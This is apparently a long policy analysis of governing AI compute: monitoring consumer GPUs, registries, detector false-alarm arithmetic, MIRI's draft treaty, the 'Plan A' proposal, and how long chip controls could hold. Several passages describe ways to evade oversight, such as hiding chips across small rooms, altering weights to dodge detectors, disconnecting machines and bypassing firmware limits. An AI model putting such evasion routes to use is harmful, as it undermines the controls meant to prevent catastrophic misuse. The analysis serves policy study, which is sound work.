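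A million gaming cards at 450 watts each would draw 450 megawatts, so satellites could find a site that housed them all. Gaming cards are hard to monitor only while they stay scattered, and scattered cards are much better suited to running independent copies of an AI model than to training one.

Consumer devices also far outnumber AI chips. At the end of 2025, there were AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, while people use well over a billion personal computers and several billion smartphones.

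### Controls in the shop, the chip and the operating system

Sales records would be the least intrusive control. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* describes a proposed global registry that would give every AI chip a unique identifier, to make smuggling harder. Governments could extend it to the strongest gaming cards. The United States already requires a licence to export these cards to China, but they qualify for an exception because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". IAPS recommends denying the exception to blacklisted companies and to future cards well suited to large AI workloads, and requiring exporters to check their customers.

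A registry would reveal somebody who buys 500 cards, but a single purchase would reveal almost nothing about the buyer, because millions of gamers buy the same product. It also wouldn't show who has a card after the owner resells it. Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards with more memory, so a card may be able to run more than its sales record suggests. Shops would have to pay for the paperwork, and buyers would lose some anonymity.

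Manufacturers could build limits into consumer chips. They have a commercial reason to do so, since a gaming card that is bad at AI pushes companies towards more expensive products. IAPS notes that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. A limit on the links between cards would make it harder to combine them for training and would hardly affect gamers, but it would not stop anyone from running a model that fits on a single card.

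Restricting inference on one card is much harder, because graphics and AI rely on similar arithmetic and many games now use small neural networks to sharpen the picture. Limiting memory would probably be most effective, but to keep a 15 GB model off a card, a manufacturer would have to sell cards with less memory than many gamers, video editors and scientists already use. Developers might respond by making the models even smaller. Owners may also remove the limits. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and within about a year mining software had bypassed the restriction.

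Neither registries nor built-in limits affect machines that people already own. If owners replaced a fifth of all devices each year, about half of the old ones would still be in use after three years, and anyone who wanted to run a forbidden model would have a reason to keep an old device. As models shrink, an old card can run more capable ones, so the remaining unrestricted devices become more dangerous even as their number falls.

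A software check could cover old machines as well. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists automatic reporting of unauthorised use among ways to monitor advanced AI chips. On a home computer, the operating system could search for files that match known models. An exact match would rarely be a mistake, but quantizing a model or training it a little further produces a different file. Checking for the activity of a running model would catch altered copies, but it would also flag people who run permitted models.

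Owners could avoid either kind of check by installing an open-source operating system or keeping the computer offline. MIRI's draft treaty raises the same problem for data-centre chips, whose owners "could simply choose not to update their chips' firmware". A stricter government could require computers to run only approved programs, as game consoles do. But the program that runs a model is short, and the weights are just numbers, so a model can run on any computer that people can program. To close that gap, the government would have to stop every owner from writing their own programs, including the vast majority who have no interest in AI weapons.

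### Control over the weights

Controlling the distribution of weights is less intrusive than monitoring devices, because a few developers release the best open-weight models and a few websites host them. If a host removes a dangerous model, people who were only curious may not find it elsewhere, but a determined person still can, because a 15 GB file fits on a cheap memory stick.

Under Plan A, the proposed regime that Alexander defends, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models from 2030 onward, but nobody would search for the old ones. This would keep each new generation of models off small machines, though users could still improve existing weights with further training and better harnesses. Developers would have to publish their research so that other companies with enough computing power could build comparable models.

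A ban on open-weight releases would hurt researchers who study weights directly and anyone who wants to use AI without sending data to a provider. In the discussion under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A, the critic points out that this includes medium-sized companies that run models on their own servers. Alexander admits that this is a real drawback. He suspects that open-weight releases may end anyway, since few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion to train.

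Stopping future releases looks like the most practical control on individual use, because it requires the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies rather than a billion computer owners. But it has to happen before a dangerous model comes out. It is already too late for models that can do expert-level work on known software flaws, since anyone can download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

### Why a good detector would mostly accuse innocent people

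Suppose a government installs a detector on 100 million computers, 1,000 of which run a forbidden model. The detector flags 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 990 computers that run the model and about a million that don't, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (d × r) ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the share of guilty machines that the detector catches, r is the share of all machines that are guilty, and f is the share of innocent machines that it flags by mistake. Here r is only 0.001%, so even a small f produces far more false flags than there are guilty machines to find.

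| False-alarm rate | Innocent machines flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 91% |

For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 innocent machines. For nine in ten to be right, which seems a reasonable minimum before police search a home, it could wrongly flag only about one in a million. For comparison, the software that recognised AI training from cloud companies' records was 95% accurate.

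Repeating the test would reduce false alarms only if its errors were independent. In that case, requiring three positive results would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million. But someone running a permitted model of the same size would probably trigger the alarm every time.

Paying investigators to follow up the flags would be affordable. If each checked one machine per working day, about 4,500 investigators could check a million machines in a year. The problem is that the inspections would be intrusive. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately but require access to the site. For consumer devices, the site is usually somebody's home, and in this example investigators would enter about a thousand homes for each forbidden model they found.

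The same detector would be much more useful after other evidence had narrowed the search. If 10,000 people had ordered certain laboratory supplies and ten of them were running a forbidden model, the detector would correctly flag about ten machines and wrongly flag about 100, so about one flag in eleven would be right. A court might accept a flag as a reason to look further at someone already under suspicion. Used this way, the detector would add to ordinary police work, but it would miss anyone who had not yet attracted attention.

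All these figures assume that guilty users don't try to avoid detection. People who know about the detector can alter the weights or disconnect the machine, and those with the most dangerous plans have the strongest reason to do so. The 99% detection rate would probably fall fastest among the people the government most wants to find.

### Plan A's estimate and its limits on production

Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is several hundred million machines. Alexander thinks even the Chinese government could barely organise this, and could not do it secretly. The largest successful decentralised training run he knows of reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips in different places.

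Rapid economic growth could make it easier to train AI on consumer hardware by greatly increasing the supply. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would introduce a cap-and-trade scheme, require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that people could not train AI on them, or do both. Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a fixed number of production permits, which companies can buy and sell. If both measures were adopted, the cap would apply only to chips of the old design, and companies could make unlimited numbers of the redesigned ones. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s at present rates, which implies growth of about 8% a year.

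A cap would raise prices for buyers, but they would not need a licence for a laptop. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* defends the plan against a critic's comparison to central planning by calling cap-and-trade the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. A cap does leave companies and buyers to decide who gets the hardware, but it still requires inspectors at the factories, and consumer chips are made in several countries.

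Better algorithms could make the trigger obsolete before production doubles. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, the share of devices required falls from 5–10% to 0.2–0.4% after three years. That would still be roughly tens of millions of machines, which would be hard to hide, but a limit based on the number of chips would not account for the change. Such a limit protects against training a given model only if progress in training methods also slows.

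The estimate offers almost no reassurance about inference. Several hundred million devices might together train a frontier model, but one gaming card can run a finished model of 27 billion parameters. A fraud campaign running 1,000 copies would need 1,000 such cards. Even a million copies would occupy fewer than one in a thousand of the world's phones and computers, although most of those are too weak to run the model. Neither a cap on production nor a redesign that blocked only training would affect someone who already owns a suitable machine.

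Plan A's consumer rules therefore do not protect against expert help to a single attacker. The plan addresses this danger through its ban on new open-weight models.

### The dispute over surveillance

Alexander argues that chip regulation resembles ordinary industrial regulation, partly because much of it already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chip makers to verify who their customers are and how well those customers' own clients protect the chips, and to have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Alexander had not noticed any objections to these rules from people who later attacked Plan A. He adds that banks already monitor ordinary purchases far more closely than Plan A would monitor computers. The losses of freedom he sees in the plan are a heavier burden on the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and the loss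 of new open-weight models.

Alexander's reassurance about surveillance is accurate for the plan as written, which would not place monitors on home computers. However, he says in *Introducing Plan A* that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, and that stopping that progress entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan is meant to avoid these interventions by finishing its work before then, so his reassurance depends on the work being done in time.

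The strongest counter-argument is that there is probably no way to identify only the dangerous uses of AI chips while preserving everyone else's privacy. An expert on AI workloads who advised the American government on its chip export controls reached this conclusion after spending months looking for one. AI chips are general-purpose, so the danger depends on what the user does with them. Defenders of chip regulation often compare them to uranium, but uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power station and leave everyone who uses the electricity alone. Whoever ran a strict system of control over computing would also hold enough power to make an authoritarian government permanent.

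The same expert accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, so the disagreement with Alexander is partly about degree. The uranium argument is weaker against a rule that only counts chips in data centres, because chips can be counted without reading what users type. It applies fully to consumer devices, because a gaming card running a forbidden model can look just like one running a permitted model.

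MIRI's draft treaty would restrict AI much more than Plan A would, but its authors do not propose monitoring consumer devices either. They expect that widespread consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous" if algorithms keep improving at the usual rate. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They propose restricting AI research instead, to prevent this situation. But that may only shift surveillance from consumer devices to research. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review of Plan A, expects that a research ban strong enough to slow AI progress tenfold would need "fairly massive and intrusive" monitoring, with AI's help.

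Restrictions on local models also increase what governments can see elsewhere, because people who cannot run a model at home have to use one in a data centre. This is the main privacy objection in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*. Plan A includes zero data retention, which means that providers do not store users' requests and answers. According to the critique, the full guarantee would cover computing equal to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide, while the limit would be 100 million with a weaker guarantee and 100 billion with none. If most of the economy runs on AI by then, nearly all of its activity would pass through machines that governments could inspect.

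A commenter replied that the American government can already obtain conversations from AI companies, and that few people run models locally. The critic compared local models to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it. As long as many ordinary people encrypt their messages, encryption alone is not grounds for suspicion. By the same base-rate arithmetic, the more innocent people run private models, the weaker a detector's flag is as evidence about any one of them. A government that wanted its detector to work would therefore have a reason to discourage private use in general.

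In the same discussion, Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private inference. Another participant objected that terrorists would then use such models to engineer pandemics. The plan's side replied that this probably would happen eventually, but that better defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

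## How long agreements based on controlling chips could hold

Controls on chips can hold back a given danger until the hardware it requires becomes small enough for monitors to miss. A rough date follows from three numbers: the required hardware R, the detection floor F, and the factor g by which R shrinks each year. After t years, the requirement has fallen to R ÷ g^t. Setting this equal to F and solving for t gives

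t = ln(R ÷ F) ÷ ln(g)

### Working out the time left

Take an attack that needs 128 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 240 copies of GLM-5.2 on shared servers.

| Detection floor F | R shrinks 4× a year | R shrinks 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 1.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 0.3 H100-equivalents | 4.4 years | 15 years |

The lower floor is roughly one top gaming card.

The faster rate combines the standard 3× a year for training algorithms with 1.34× a year for the energy efficiency of chips. Better chips shorten t because they fit more H100-equivalents into a room or device that nobody notices, even though they don't change the number of H100-equivalents required. The slower rate roughly matches the gains that people who train small models from scratch seem to have made. Both rates come mostly from studies of training, so t will differ if the hardware needed to run a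 model shrinks at a different pace.

Lowering F from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.3 would gain a government less than three years at the faster rate. To do it, the government would have to monitor machines with 1/53 as much computing power, many of them in people's homes.

A hundredfold error in R moves the date by 3.3 years at the faster rate and 11 years at the slower one. The estimates for a large cyberattack differ by up to a factor of a thousand. If the attack takes 1.28 H100-equivalents, a floor of 16 was too high from the start.

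Larger projects take longer to shrink to the floor of 16 H100-equivalents. A million copies of GLM-5.2 need about 540,000 H100-equivalents, and that requirement would take 7.5 or 26 years to fall to 16. If the organisers can split the project across 100 hidden rooms with 16 H100-equivalents each, it would reach the floor 3.3 or 11 years sooner.

The formula assumes smooth progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. If an advance of that size reduced R in the example today, a floor of 16 would last about four weeks at the faster rate, instead of a year and a half. Physical limits could make the controls last longer. Present chip technology can probably improve only about 200-fold on the H100, and a model's weights have to take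 up some space. If R stops shrinking before it reaches F, the controls don't expire.

Governments can also try to change g and F, and the two most detailed proposals for an international agreement do this in different ways.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto decisions by its technical body. Within 120 days, member states would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

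The limit applies to memory as well as speed, so a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total in 16 H100s. Forty RTX 5090 cards reach that figure, half as many as the speed limit alone would allow. Three desktop computers with 512 GB each would exceed it if the technical body decided their processors were AI chips.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. These limits were chosen to fit the limit on chips. 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster could not easily do a prohibited run.

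Better algorithms would undo this arrangement. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could do in 12 weeks what used to take them two years. The coalition could lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, a step the draft mentions, but that would gain less than eight months. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft argues that this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

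The figure of 16 is a legal limit, and nobody has shown that monitors could find clusters that small. The researchers themselves rate clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and clusters of 10,000 as probably easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search may become quite difficult below 100. In a country that enforces the rules, sales records and whistleblowers might bring F close to 16 for private owners. If a government helps hide the chips, F could well be above 1,000. An attack that needs 128 H100-equivalents is already below 1,000.

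How long an agreement could hold also depends on which countries join. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

The draft, from August 2025, would let people go on using existing models, which it said were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. It warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, so anyone adopting the draft now would first need to settle whether controls on training are still enough.

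### Plan A and the chips it would not find

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI development continue under supervision. As *Introducing Plan A* describes it, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports their estimate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

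*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a smaller central estimate of how much AI computing a competently run Chinese project could divert, about 0.5% of the world's total. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post about open research questions quotes an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for that figure.

At the end of 2025, 0.5% of the world's stock of AI chips was about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.5% was about 300,000. Plan A projects that the stock will grow a great deal before an agreement starts. The same commenter gives Plan A's median for the secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could run nearly 3 million copies of GLM-5.2. A small hidden share of the world's stock could therefore still be a large amount of computing power.

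The planners argue that a secret project would stay too small to matter for ten years because research takes chips. Their best guess is that with a tenth of the computing, an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) would go six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A secret project with 0.5% would have about a twenty-fifth as much, so it would go about 12 times more slowly (6^(log₁₀ 25)). In Plan A's scenario, the agreement begins roughly a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so the project would need about 12 years, or between 6 and 18 across the planners' range.

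This supports the claim for the central estimate but not for the full 1.5%. A project of that size would be only about five times slower than OpenAI and would need about five years.

The duration formula gives a less favourable result. Suppose that building a dangerous AI would at first take all the AI chips in the world. A project with 0.5% of them would have a two-hundredth of what it needs. If the requirement fell by a factor of 4 each year, the project would have enough chips after 3.8 years. It would remain short of chips for ten years only if the requirement fell by a factor of less than 1.7 each year. Plan A's decade therefore depends on a large slowdown in algorithmic progress, which the plan tries to bring about.

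It also intends to make nearly all training methods public, so that regulators and outside researchers can check them. The co-author estimates that secret projects could then use 38% of everyone else's progress. If auditors instead worked in isolation and passed on only information relevant to safety, the figure would be 24%. The strictest secrecy would reduce it to 7%, but outsiders would learn almost nothing.

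A commenter also objected by comparing chips to the brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million minds if somebody found the right algorithm. The AI Futures Project's side answered that the plan holds back algorithms and adds chips because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. This answer is fair as long as the algorithms can be held back.

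Hidden chips also wear out. A participant in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks most fail after about five years of use, and a secret project could not easily replace them. The planners also hope that better lie detectors and ways of auditing AI without exposing private data will later reveal secret projects.

Even so, the co-author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or forces the others to abandon it, at around 20%, and the risk that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. If these guesses are roughly right, politics is more likely than hidden hardware to end Plan A. The plan may also never begin. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about it, report that its authors give it or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

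### Slowing algorithms

Algorithms contribute more to g than chips do, so slowing algorithmic progress gains more time than slowing chip progress. An example is the attack that needs 128 H100-equivalents, with a floor of 16.

| Policy | Yearly shrinkage g | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4× | 1.5 years |
| Chip efficiency stops improving | 3× | 1.9 years |
| Algorithms improve half as fast | 2.3× | 2.5 years |
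| Both | 1.7× | 3.8 years |

"Half as fast" means that a gain which used to take one year takes two. One critic commenting on the announcement doubts that regulators could slow gains more than this. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a method for making its AI smoother to use. The method also makes the model subtly smarter, but no standard test shows it. The American regulator has 200 staff and a queue of complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, two American companies have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. He says governments are better at controlling chips and the factories that make them, because these are physical objects.

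Others think Plan A is too lenient. A commenter on the announcement argues that AI advanced mainly because researchers gave their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer, and that governments should penalise people who share new methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, Plan A's lead author, replied that such penalties would have some benefits, but would raise the usual objections to restricting speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to the idea if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm.

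Another participant argued that secrecy would keep a method for running superintelligence on little hardware from criminals, but not from the two governments that matter most to the agreement. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories to keep discoveries secret, both governments would learn of any such method, and each could then use it without the other noticing.

The law on such restrictions is unsettled, at least in the United States. MIRI's draft cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates the right to free speech. The draft's other precedents are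 secrecy orders on patents and the rules that treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996. Neither gives much reason to expect such restrictions to work, since strong cryptography spread worldwide anyway.

Paying researchers to do something else would raise fewer legal problems. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. AI researchers would cost much more, but there may be few enough of them to make this affordable.

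### Letting chips accumulate

Because Plan A holds algorithms back, most of its progress comes from adding chips, and the accumulated chips make a breakdown of the plan more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares these chips to flammable structures that a city builds while it holds off a fire.

He reads the plan to mean that the world's AI computing grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A breakdown in 2033 would therefore lead to an explosion 25 times as fast as one without the plan, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. The planners' own uncertainty changes these figures a lot. If each tenfold increase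 made the explosion 3.5 times faster instead of five, it would be 12 or 150 times as fast, and a year's progress would still take only a month or a couple of days.

Public research adds to the danger because companies would publish methods that the two governments then forbid them to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could apply years of banned improvements at once.

Plan A proposes letting each side destroy the other's data centres. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. The American chips would stop working without regular messages from China, and vice versa. If the agreement failed, each country could at least destroy its own chips as it withdrew, leaving both with the smaller stock they had agreed in advance to keep at home.

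Davidson doubts that this would work in time, because a country might need days to detect a violation and decide what to do. He worries most that it would decide to do nothing. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation, but here the same reluctance would protect the violator. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the robot-run economy, or the rival would soon rebuild. Leaders would have to accept immediate and certain losses to prevent a danger they might no longer believe in.

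Davidson suggests the reverse arrangement, in which governments stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. Secret projects would benefit more under this arrangement, because software leaks. Developers could reduce leakage by favouring methods that only work on large clusters or special hardware. Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because a government can add chips later much more easily than it can persuade people to destroy chips worth trillions of dollars. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he supports the basic idea of Plan A.

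The choice also depends on which failure one expects. Extra chips help keep a secret project's share small while the agreement lasts, but make things worse if it breaks down. The co-author's figures, 20% for secret projects and 50% for breakdown, seem to favour Davidson's side. But they are rough guesses, and the co-author thinks a successful secret project would be slightly worse than a breakdown.

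### Stopping progress in hardware

Limiting the supply of chips also slows progress in algorithms, because researchers can run fewer experiments. Someone who worked on Plan A for months prefers a version that heavily restricts the supply of chips but doesn't restrict ideas. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

The critic who imagined the Indian company would go further and destroy a large part of the world's AI chips, advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. He estimates that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, and could use that time to negotiate another agreement. He also thinks spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding a secret project.

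Kokotajlo thinks this may be as good as Plan A, but sees a drawback. Without supervised data centres, a secret project with 100,000 chips might be the most powerful AI project anywhere, and ten years of work on algorithms could bring it close to superintelligence. The same project would be insignificant in a world full of supervised data centres.

A related dispute is whether such controls could hold in the very long run. Pessimists think people will eventually be able to train superintelligence on a home computer unless governments adopt controls far more intrusive than nuclear inspections. Others reply that chips and algorithms need not keep improving. They argue that if progress threatened to make home computers dangerous, governments could stop it decades beforehand, and could also require AI chips that cost more than about $1,000 to run only approved code. They think the controls could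 last a century or more.

The pessimists reply that 10 to 15 years is more realistic for machines somewhat larger than a laptop, because small experiments are enough for some algorithmic progress. They also question the nuclear analogy. Governments watch anyone who builds a device to enrich uranium, but they let physicists study new kinds of laser that might one day make enrichment cheap. If similar basic research could produce a much more efficient kind of AI, a ban on industrial projects would not prevent it.

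Much of this disagreement is about whether progress requires large companies. If it does, closing a few dozen of them could reduce g to nearly 1 without anyone monitoring private computers. If a few theorists could find the crucial idea, neither a chip limit nor a ban on large laboratories would reliably stop them. The evidence that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale favours the optimists, but it comes from existing methods, so it cannot rule out a different kind of AI.

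### Using the time for defence

Some researchers don't expect chip controls to last but value the time they provide. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so governments can learn about it from them before others have it. The paper recommends that governments require these developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results. It also recommends that, where an attacker would have a large advantage, governments prepare ways to restrict a capability before it spreads.

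Open-weight models now usually follow the leading closed models within months, so delaying the release of weights would give defenders more time to prepare for misuse by individuals than lowering the limit on chips would.

MIRI doesn't think defence is enough. It expects at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. Even where defenders win in the end, there may be a period when attackers can use AI to break into systems that nobody has secured yet. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but weaker objections to preparing defences against dangers that no limit on chips can stop, such as expert help from a single copy of a model.

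Such defences have to work without anyone knowing which computer helped the attacker:

- **Hacking:** Operators of hospitals, power grids and banks need to install security fixes within hours, because open-weight models can already turn a published fix into an attack. They also need to replace old software that nobody maintains.
- **Biology:** Companies that make DNA to order need to screen their orders, and health services need to detect a new disease early. Protective equipment has to be in store already, since vaccines take time.
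- **Fraud:** Banks and employers need ways to confirm who someone is that don't depend on a voice, a face on a screen or a well-written message.
- **Large secret projects:** Inspectors need working devices to check what chips are doing, and governments need to have agreed how to respond to a violation.

Chips that count their own operations would probably take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and spread. Of the four cases for an attack that needs 128 H100-equivalents, only the 15-year case leaves enough time. Fitting devices to existing chips would be faster. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that a capable state could not easily defeat without being caught, and MIRI hopes inspectors could then retrofit tracked chips in another one or two. The total of three to seven years might fit within the 4.4 or 5.1 years of the middle cases if work began at once.

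Less work has gone into planning the other defences than into tracking chips. Plan A's scenario includes a $100 trillion budget in the mid-2030s for defence against biological attacks, hacking and AI-driven persuasion. The day after publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project listed deciding how to spend that money as work still to be done.
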